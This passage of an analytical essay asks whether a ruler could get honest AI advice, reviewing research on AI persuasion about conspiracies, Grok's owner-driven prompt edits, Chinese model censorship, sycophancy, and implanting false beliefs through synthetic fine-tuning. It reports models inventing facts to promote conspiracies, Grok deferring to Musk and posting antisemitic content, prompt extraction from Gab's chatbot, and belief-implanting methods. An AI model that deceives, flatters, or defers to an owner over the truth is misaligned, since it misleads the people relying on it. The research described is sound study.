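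Rabb and colleagues also asked people to rate how favourably they saw Jews, again from 0 to 100. On average the conversation made no significant difference. But among the 266 people who had started below 50, it raised the rating by 7.3 points more than the unrelated conversation did, an increase of about 25%. That implies their average rating rose from roughly 29 to around 37, which is still unfavourable.

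The researchers conclude that conspiracy beliefs help to cause prejudice against Jews. That is plausible, since the AI was told to concentrate on facts and not to scold. However, hearing someone patiently defend Jews against an accusation might improve people's feelings in ways that don't depend on changing their beliefs. The change in attitude is also less secure than the change in belief. When the researchers simply compared the groups at the follow-up, they no longer found a significant difference in how people who had started with unfavourable views saw Jews.

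More than three-quarters of the participants had rated Jews at 50 or above while believing at least one of these theories. Some were probably being polite, but if most meant it, a person can accept a factual premise of Nazism without sharing the hatred, and others may hate Jews without needing that premise. The arguments also changed beliefs less among people who accepted the most antisemitic theories or liked Jews least, who most resemble a fanatical ruler. Nobody asked the participants what they thought Jews deserved, so the experiment provides little evidence about moral premises.

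### Stolen elections and assassinations

Beliefs tied to a leader or a party might be harder to give up. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Arguing with an AI made them less confident in these claims than either an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. It made no significant difference whether the AI appealed to a person's values or just supplied information. Those who believed the claims most strongly changed most, though their confidence also had the most room to fall.

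Arguing about a recent event is harder because fewer facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of two attacks, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 472 participants in the first experiment and 1,042 in the second suspected some kind of conspiracy.

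Talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about the assassination attempt on Trump by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. It also reduced belief more than a sheet of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about the gunman, so the AI relied less on evidence and spent more time on what remained uncertain, telling people that an unanswered question isn't proof of a plot.

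Advice of this kind could matter a great deal to a ruler, because reprisals often follow attacks. In November 1938 a Jewish teenager shot a German diplomat in Paris. The Nazis blamed a Jewish conspiracy and launched a pogrom across Germany. An honest advisor could have said within hours that there was no evidence of a conspiracy, but the leaders who ordered the pogrom wanted a pretext more than an explanation.

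It is unclear whether people carry such caution over to the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had argued with the AI were less likely than others to say that the truth about this second case would stay hidden. But arguing with it about Kirk's death did not significantly change what people believed a few weeks later about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan.

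### AI that argues for the conspiracy

In all these experiments the AI argued for what was almost certainly true, so they don't show whether it persuaded people because it was right. An AI might be equally convincing with invented facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this possibility directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

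The table shows how many points belief changed on the usual scale. Unless otherwise noted, the models were allowed to make things up.

| Model | After arguing for the theory | After arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with orders to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
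| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, truth had no consistent advantage over falsehood. GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, and its standard safeguards made almost no difference. When researchers told the newer models to promote a conspiracy theory, most of them made many false claims. A fact-check rated 41% of Claude's relevant claims false, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's.

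GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but three of the four companies had not.

People also liked the misleading AI better. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, they rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and found it less adversarial. They did not think it was more biased than the truthful AI, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The researchers suggest that this is partly because participants had picked theories they found somewhat believable, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them. An advisor that affirmed a ruler's beliefs would have the same advantage, and the ruler would start out far more convinced than these participants were.

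Ordering the AI to use only accurate arguments cut its misleading effect by about two-thirds. In some conversations the AI began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. In others it still misled people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A ruler's engineers could therefore build an advisor that never stated a falsehood but still confirmed his doctrine. He would learn more from an AI that also told him which facts counted against his doctrine.

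The AI was more persuasive in some respects when it argued for the truth. In the same experiment without safeguards, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. When the AI corrected its false claims in a second conversation, belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. One man's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o argued for this, then fell to 10% after the correction.

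But the correction came immediately and began by telling people that the AI had misled them. Someone who has an affirming advisor built for himself would be unlikely to arrange such a correction. The experiments also did not test what happens when an AI repeats the same falsehoods for years.

The researchers found a larger advantage for truth in what people were willing to say in public. They asked participants to write a social media post and rate how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people ready to post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points. After the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by no more than about 9 points with any model. Costello and colleagues think people may be careful about posting claims that could turn out to be false, because this would damage their reputations. Under a fanatical government, the safest thing to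 post is the official doctrine, so the same caution would discourage people from posting truths that contradict it.

### From paid volunteers to a dictator

The participants in these experiments were mostly Americans who take online surveys for money. They did not know they would be discussing conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. A ruler, by contrast, would have to choose to talk to an honest AI about his doctrine, and he could stop whenever he liked. Costello and colleagues thought in 2024 that few entrenched believers would seek out a chatbot that argued with them. They also left open whether the method would work on people active in conspiracy groups.

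None of these experiments recruited members of an extremist movement. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) perhaps comes closest to testing a hostile audience. In it, chatbots held 553 conversations with people who had posted toxic comments online. Some users reflected on what they had written and were open to changing. Others justified themselves, became frustrated or tried to provoke the bot. When a bot asked one man why he had written his comment, he answered with another insult about the other person's nationality. The bots' replies stayed patient, but patience is of little use once someone stops replying, and half of the conversations ended after three messages or fewer from each side.

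Distrust of the AI also weakens its power to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT discuss economics with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. In the strongest version, they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party.

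This warning reduced the effect of the conversation by 28%. Among people who had held their view strongly, it lowered the share who gave it up completely from 34% to 22%. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, rather than ignoring the AI.

About three-quarters of the effect remained, which is encouraging, but a short warning creates only mild distrust. The participants had no reason to think anyone had built ChatGPT to deceive them personally. A dictator might well suspect this of a foreign model, and if he thought there was an even chance that his enemies had rigged it, as in the earlier example, its denials would hardly change his mind.

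The arguments might be more persuasive if they came from a person. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026), Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues had a chatbot argue with people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a human, whom they saw as more neutral. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had found similar effects either way. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on questions of health, or that they have become warier of it in general. A truthful advisor could not pretend to be human, but a minister could present its arguments as his own, though he would then run the same risks as Peng.

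The participants also had very little to lose by changing their minds. They did it in private, nobody they knew would find out, and none of them had to consider whether he had killed people for nothing. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, participants who said that most people close to them shared their belief still moved about 7 points further than the control group. But having friends who believe in a plot is very different from commanding an army and a police force whose officers swore loyalty to the doctrine.

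Unlike the volunteers, a ruler could talk to his advisor every day for years. More argument about the same claim might not help much, since a full conversation achieved only slightly more than a single message. The advisor could do more by moving on to other claims. It might first discuss whether a particular official is really a traitor, and only later whether the nation has the enemies the ruler imagines.

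The experiments offer little evidence about what people do once they have changed their minds. In the 2024 experiments, participants became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, but the original analysis found no clear change in their willingness to join a protest in support of it. After Kirk's assassination, the researchers found that arguing with the AI had not affected support for political violence. Support averaged about 12 out of 100 both for people who had argued with the AI and for those who had discussed something else, so there was little to reduce.

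## Grok and DeepSeek: models altered to suit an owner or a state

The volunteers who argued with an AI about conspiracy theories had no control over it, because the researchers wrote its instructions. A ruler would have control over his own advisor, and he would get honest advice only if he didn't use that control to make the advisor dishonest. Elon Musk and the Chinese government already have this kind of power over AI systems. If people with less extreme views than a fanatical ruler change an AI because they dislike its answers, he would probably do the same.

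### Grok and its owner

In April 2023, Musk announced that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI", because he thought OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct. His company xAI released Grok that November. Grok answers questions publicly on X, Musk's social network, so anyone can see when its answers contradict him.

In June 2025, Grok wrote that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI rewrote Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false,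 offensive things on X?*, and to treat some media reporting as biased, according to Fortune (2025). When the *New York Times* tested these instructions, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016, according to The Decoder.

The newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok, using the system prompts xAI had published on different dates. By 11 July, changes to the prompts had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). Grok's business version, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. So xAI could shift many answers by editing a few sentences, though not all in the direction Musk wanted.

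Some of the changes concerned opinions more than facts. That July, a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk promised a fix by morning. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Grok then answered "low fertility rates", one of Musk's main concerns. Researchers can count political killings, but no evidence could show which of these two answers is right.

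The table lists the main episodes of 2025 and whether xAI's management intended them.

| Date | What happened | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| February | The system prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation | No, according to xAI, which blamed an employee |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | No, an employee had changed the prompt without permission |
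| 6 July | xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims | Yes |
| 8 July | Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | No, according to xAI, which blamed a code update |
| 10 July | Users noticed Grok looking up Musk's opinions before it answered | No, according to xAI |
| 11 July | xAI told Grok not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Yes |
| 15 July | xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers | Yes |

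Both changes that xAI blamed on employees suited Musk, who has himself said that white South Africans face genocide. This doesn't show that he ordered them. Employees can guess what an owner would like, as Chinese officials in 1958 guessed what harvest figures Mao wanted to hear.

The antisemitic posts of 8 July were the worst episode. In one hour, Grok repeated more than 100 times a phrase that neo-Nazis use about Jews, according to a letter from members of Congress, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company apologized four days after the posts. It said that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). One of these instructions told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically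 correct" (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*).

The Decoder instead attributes the posts to the deliberate change of 6 July. xAI's later behaviour gives some support to its own account, since the company is unlikely to have restored that instruction a week later if it thought the instruction had caused the posts. But someone at xAI had also written the old instructions on purpose. The praise for Hitler seems to have been an unintended result of the company's wanting a chatbot that offended certain people.

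Grok's habit of looking up Musk's opinions may be more relevant to a ruler's advisor. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes how the programmer Simon Willison noticed it when he asked Grok controversial questions. xAI explained that Grok had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, and had then searched for what the company or Musk thought. If that is right, Grok worked out who its owner was and deferred to him without being ordered to. In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated it into "absurdly positive" statements about him.

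### Grok in late 2026

In October 2026 the design studio Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, published a test of how AI models would vote in nearly 500 American races. Sizov (2026), in *Grok obyraie respublikantsiv, a OpenAI obyraie demokrativ* (Grok Chooses Republicans, and OpenAI Chooses Democrats), reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

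The researchers used the developer interface and required the models to name one candidate. The ordinary Grok and ChatGPT apps refused to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect what its users see. Parikh replied that simple tricks had got the apps to recommend largely the same candidates.

Grok's 92% is not a reliable measure of Musk's influence. GPT-6.1 Sol leaned even more heavily the other way, though no owner had publicly demanded that. Much of Grok's preference also seems to have come from what it read online. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok relied partly on conservative sources, and that without access to the web it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. But the researchers also found extra instructions, hidden from users, in some of Grok's requests. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May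 2025 so that the public could check them, but those prompts are a less useful check if other instructions stay hidden.

### The duty to uphold "core socialist values"

Chinese law requires companies to control the political content their models produce. Article 4 of the government's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. It also bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. According to *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion must assess the service's safety and file its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services completed this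 process.

Under the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, a model can pass only if at least 90% of its sampled answers contain none of 31 listed risks. A company must also reject a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy". DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard, alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, the tests consist of 1,000 general questions and 300 that the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of those 300.

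To pass, a model has to talk about China's political system and say acceptable things about it, so a company can't just have its model refuse to discuss politics. The standard requires an answer to every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out forbidden content. It builds on a technical document from February 2024, which had testers ask about subjects including China's political system, history and national heroes, and allowed a model to refuse no more than 5% of these questions.

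The regulator also checks services after their release. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data and that others had improved their filters for political content.

These rules cover services offered to the public. The Interim Measures exempt AI that an organization uses without offering it to people in China, so the country's leaders could legally consult a model without these restrictions. Outsiders don't know whether they do. The rules therefore show what the government wants the public to read, but its leaders may want quite different information for themselves.

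### What audits of Chinese models found

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, including Chinese systems from 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused less than 3% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models they checked. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby inscription praises Mao.

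Training on censored text may explain part of the gap between Chinese and American models, but Pan and Xu give two reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, and asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than asking an American model instead of a Chinese one. They caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the gap. ChatGLM, which refused least, dates from before the Interim Measures, but it also came out of a university, which could also explain why it refused less.

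More recent Chinese models refuse less and endorse the official position more. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, while most other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often gave the official position as their answer. One would expect this from a standard that punishes both forbidden answers and unnecessary refusals. The German company Aleph Alpha found something similar when it tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

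The same model may give different answers to different audiences. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. CAISI has an interest in the result, since the Commerce Secretary used its earlier report on DeepSeek to announce that "American AI dominates", as NIST records. But Ozerov found the same effect of language, and that telling models they were working in the United States generally made them less favourable to China. When he asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash in English whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and gave evidence. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes an exception, in which Alibaba's Qwen followed the leadership's line more closely in English than in Chinese.

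Chinese models sometimes bring official doctrine into answers about other subjects. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, asked models about human rights, political opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to the Chinese government's messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in question. A Chinese official who asked such a model about unrest in a neighbouring state could get a statement of Chinese policy. He would probably ask in Mandarin, in which 59% of answers had substantial party framing, compared with 24% in English.

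### Filters and training

Some of the restrictions lie outside the model. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, other companies can run copies of them. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) compared two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one on DeepSeek's own service and one on Amazon's servers, with a panel of other models. On Chinese topics, only the answers from DeepSeek's service differed significantly from the panel's. Neither copy stood out on American politics. The paper also found a similar pattern at Meta, whose own chatbot gave unusual answers to questions about Meta, while the published version of the same model didn't.

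Training restricts these models too. In *R1dacted* (2025), researchers collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and tried them on DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13% of them, so the restrictions had grown much stronger from V3 to R1. Arbabi and Kerschbaum may have missed milder restrictions in the Amazon copy, because their method looks for answers that stand out from those of other models.

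*InfoOps Bench* (2026) shows control through both training and filters. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of ordinary political requests but only 18% of those critical of China. Moonshot's interface blocked 55 of 200 such prompts before its model could answer them. Users who want the truth can get around a filter by running the model themselves, but they would have to retrain a model that had learned to give official answers.

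A state can also influence an AI that it doesn't control. Waight and colleagues (2026) found Chinese state media in the data that developers use to train models. When they trained an openly available model on more of this material, it became more positive about Chinese leaders and institutions. Commercial models were also more positive when asked in Chinese. Fortune (2026) points out that these findings don't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies. They do mean that an honest developer could give a ruler an advisor shaped by the ruler's own propaganda, as Farrell, Newman and Wallace predicted.

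### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is that a model must be truthful when users ask for facts and must acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

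Supporters say the order protects truth from developers who would distort it for political ends. The order's main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders, as Google's Gemini did in 2024, for which Google apologized. The truthfulness the order requires is close to what defines a truthful advisor, and an agency that uses AI to plan policy has good reason to want it.

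Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Senator Edward Markey, say the order imposes a viewpoint in the name of neutrality. It singles out "diversity, equity and inclusion" as a dogma and names no conservative equivalent. It also lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among that dogma's concepts, although researchers study both empirically. A cautious company might train its models to avoid these subjects, and users would learn less about them. I think the critics are right about the list. Even without it, some official would have to decide which answers count as truthful, and that official might have strong opinions.

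So far the government has applied the order mostly through paperwork. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to update their procedures by March 2026. It asked sellers for documents about how their models work and a way to report biased answers, but did not set a test like the Chinese one. In March the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, proposed a contract clause with similar requirements.

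The government's dealings with Grok suggest that it has not applied the order strictly. In August 2025, Public Citizen and other campaign groups argued that Grok violated the order's principles and asked the government not to use it. The following month, the General Services Administration made Grok available to agencies for 42 cents each.

The order also leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to everyone else, which Chinese companies can't do.

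### Gab's chatbots

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, has gone further than any of these companies. Its founder, Andrew Torba, urged Christians in 2023 to join the "AI arms race", and in early 2024 Gab offered its users dozens of chatbot characters, including Adolf Hitler. Users got the default character, Arya, to reveal its instructions by asking it to repeat the text it had received. In these instructions, Gab described Arya as unbiased and impartial but also told it to believe that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged.

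Arya is clearly an affirming advisor, and it cost very little to make. It isn't clear how many people believed it, or how many of its users already held the same beliefs. Gab advertised it as "unbiased" rather than as a chatbot that takes its users' side. It seems to have thought they would prefer one that agreed with them while claiming to be objective.

### Why people want an AI that agrees with them

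The philosopher Dan Williams argues in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2022) that people often want to hold a belief because it flatters them or shows loyalty to their group, but they can't just decide to believe it. They need reasons that will satisfy themselves and the people they talk to, and good reasons take time and skill to produce. Pundits, preachers and newspapers supply these reasons in return for money, attention and status from their audiences. Competition among them makes the reasons more convincing.

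On this account, propaganda mostly equips people to defend what they already wanted to believe. A chatbot could do this very easily, because it can write a new defence for each user and answer objections from the user's friends. But users have to think the arguments are honest, which may be why Gab called Arya impartial. This also fits Carl Shulman's point about the fig leaf.

Williams's theory doesn't describe everyone. Many of the conspiracy believers in the recent experiments became somewhat less confident when they saw good evidence. If they had wanted only rationalizations, they should have resisted it. People also want accuracy when mistakes would hurt them. Mao needed to know how much grain there was, but nothing forced him to find out whether history leads to communism.

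AI companies can unintentionally supply this market by training sycophantic models. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied the kind of human ratings that developers use in training, where a rater picks the better of two answers. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer raters picked. Models trained on such ratings gave way easily, and one version of Claude wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

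In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and ChatGPT began to praise absurd business plans and encourage people's delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Later that year, Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a quarrel with a flattering AI became more certain that they were in the right, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

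A ruler would be an extreme case of the same problem, because an advisor trained on his reactions would have only one rater.

### What resisted the changes

In a July 2025 post quoted by Maginative, Musk complained that the internet, which models learn from, contains far more left-wing nonsense than right-wing nonsense because "The right doesn’t write very much!" The month before, he had proposed using Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retraining it on the result. That would be far more expensive than editing a system prompt, and errors in the original Grok could carry over to the retrained one.

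The Chinese government faced the same difficulty. According to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, officials first drafted a rule that all training data had to reflect core socialist values. The rule would have cut Chinese companies off from much of the wider internet and set them back by months, and the government didn't put it into effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a broader pattern, in which the government tightened its control of technology when it felt confident and loosened it after 2022 to help growth. Competition with American companies thus gave Chinese models some access to uncensored text, but their answers to users remained censored.

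Customers have not punished censorship very much either. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that foreigners have adopted Chinese AI despite the censorship. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, reports that in the first half of 2025, developers used Alibaba's Qwen as the starting point for 39% of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Someone who wants a cheap model to write software may not care how it answers questions about Taiwan. Still, an East Asia Forum article, summarized in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), calls political control a "stability tax" that makes foreigners distrust Chinese AI.

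Public exposure worked better on scandals than on gradual changes. xAI disabled Grok's replies within a day of the Hitler posts and apologized, and it altered Grok's instructions after Willison and others showed that Grok was consulting Musk's opinions. It did not similarly reverse the rightward changes that the *New York Times* documented. In China, a company has more to fear from the regulator if its model is too frank than from embarrassing audits that researchers publish abroad.

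Access to other models makes alterations easier to notice and sometimes to undo. Users can ask Grok and ChatGPT the same question, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions China censors. But Ozerov found that although some adapted versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, the original lean could still show through. People in China have fewer alternatives because the government began blocking ChatGPT in early 2023. Some people who can choose freely will choose the model that agrees with them.

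A ruler's private AI advisor would avoid most of this pressure, because it would have no customers to lose and outsiders couldn't test it. His engineers would still probably have to start with a model trained on a large part of the internet, including much that contradicts him. Training it to deny those facts might not erase them from the model, but that might not matter to him if it no longer stated them.

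## Experiments that train false beliefs into models

A ruler who has engineers train his doctrine into an AI will probably also want it to design weapons, plan factories and predict his enemies' actions. If false beliefs made it worse at this work, he would have to choose between an AI that repeats his doctrine and one that makes him more powerful, and even a fanatic might then tolerate an honest advisor.

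*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that fanatics who make their AIs conform may lose out to rivals who optimize theirs for finding the truth, and that this disadvantage may grow as the world becomes more complex. But it also suggests that the fanatics would lose much less if their AIs compartmentalized as they do and reasoned accurately in private. Since 2025, researchers have trained false beliefs into many language models, mostly to study AI safety, and their results bear on both predictions.

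### Cakes at 450 degrees

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller collection of text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, the text is written as if it came from an imaginary world where a false claim is true. Researchers describe this world in a few paragraphs, and a language model then writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in it. Some of these documents state the claim outright, while others take it for granted.

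*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model can easily learn to repeat such a sentence, so the researchers tested how deeply the belief went. They had the model write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. They told it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue with it for four rounds. Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it represents a statement as true.

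Most of the beliefs were robust. The model used the claims in its work and its estimates, and it defended them in debate, sometimes trying to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference in a test on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In one case, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. Putting a false claim in Llama's instructions, which is how xAI made many of its changes to Grok, had a shallower effect, as Llama used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged.

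The training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. After learning from documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, Llama used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as the error. Using a stricter kind of probe on a smaller model, they could also distinguish most implanted claims from real knowledge. The exceptions were highly plausible claims about recent events.

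A fanatical ideology contains some claims that a model has little reason to doubt, such as that a particular minister met a foreign spy last month. Other claims, such as that a whole people is stupid, contradict a lot of what the model has learned about genetics, history and thousands of individuals. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims, and they note that they did not try to implant interconnected belief systems or beliefs about values. A doctrine might be harder to implant than a single claim because it contradicts more of what the model knows, or easier because its claims support one another.

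*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that a model with an implanted belief may just be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. A ruler might not care, as long as the model always acted as if it held the belief.

### When the party line changes

Fine-tuning a model again every time a doctrine changes would be inconvenient. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested a way to avoid this. They fine-tuned small models on documents about thousands of false claims, placing before each document the claim it assumed. When they then put a new claim in the same position, the model often treated it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, this happened 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on 10,000 claims.

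One of their test claims was that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The researchers asked the model how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is, to see whether the claim had spread to its estimates. In another case, a model invented authorities to support a false claim and dismissed the truth as outdated. Under pressure, models abandoned these beliefs more readily than beliefs implanted by separate fine-tuning. Sutradhar and Roger suspect that more capable models will be harder to mislead, but Slocum and colleagues found that implanting beliefs worked better on larger models.

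Training can also backfire. *Negation Neglect* describes models trained on documents that said the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, but repeatedly warned that the story was false. The models then answered questions as if he had won. Across a set of such stories, the average rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. A regime that trained its AI on pamphlets denouncing a heresy might therefore teach it to believe the heresy, though the effect may be weaker when a model has already learned that a claim is false.

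### What censored models still know

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) investigated whether censored Chinese models still contain information that they don't give users. They asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of the Uyghurs.

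The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones. When the researchers asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur culture, one model usually answered that the government protects it. At other times it described restrictions on the Uyghur language in schools, so it must have learned about them. The censored models could also judge which of their own answers were false, almost as accurately as an uncensored model could. The researchers found ways to get more truthful answers from these models and from larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

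The researchers chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, so the models may lack other knowledge altogether. Still, the results suggest that a ruler's analysts could recover facts that his affirming advisor denies in public. A successor who wanted the truth might do the same.

The results only partly support the idea that an AI would reason accurately in private. A model can retain a fact without using it when it plans a budget, and nothing in this study suggests that the models hid their knowledge to stay useful.

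### The cost in general ability

How much ability a model loses seems to depend largely on when engineers implant the false belief. Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, then teach it to follow instructions and answer questions. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the finished version of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on five false claims. They also tried a method they call grafting, in which they fine-tuned the version from the end of the first stage and added the resulting changes to the finished model. The table shows averages across the five claims, on scales with a maximum of 100.

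| Version of Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Telling real things from invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Fine-tuned after it was finished | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

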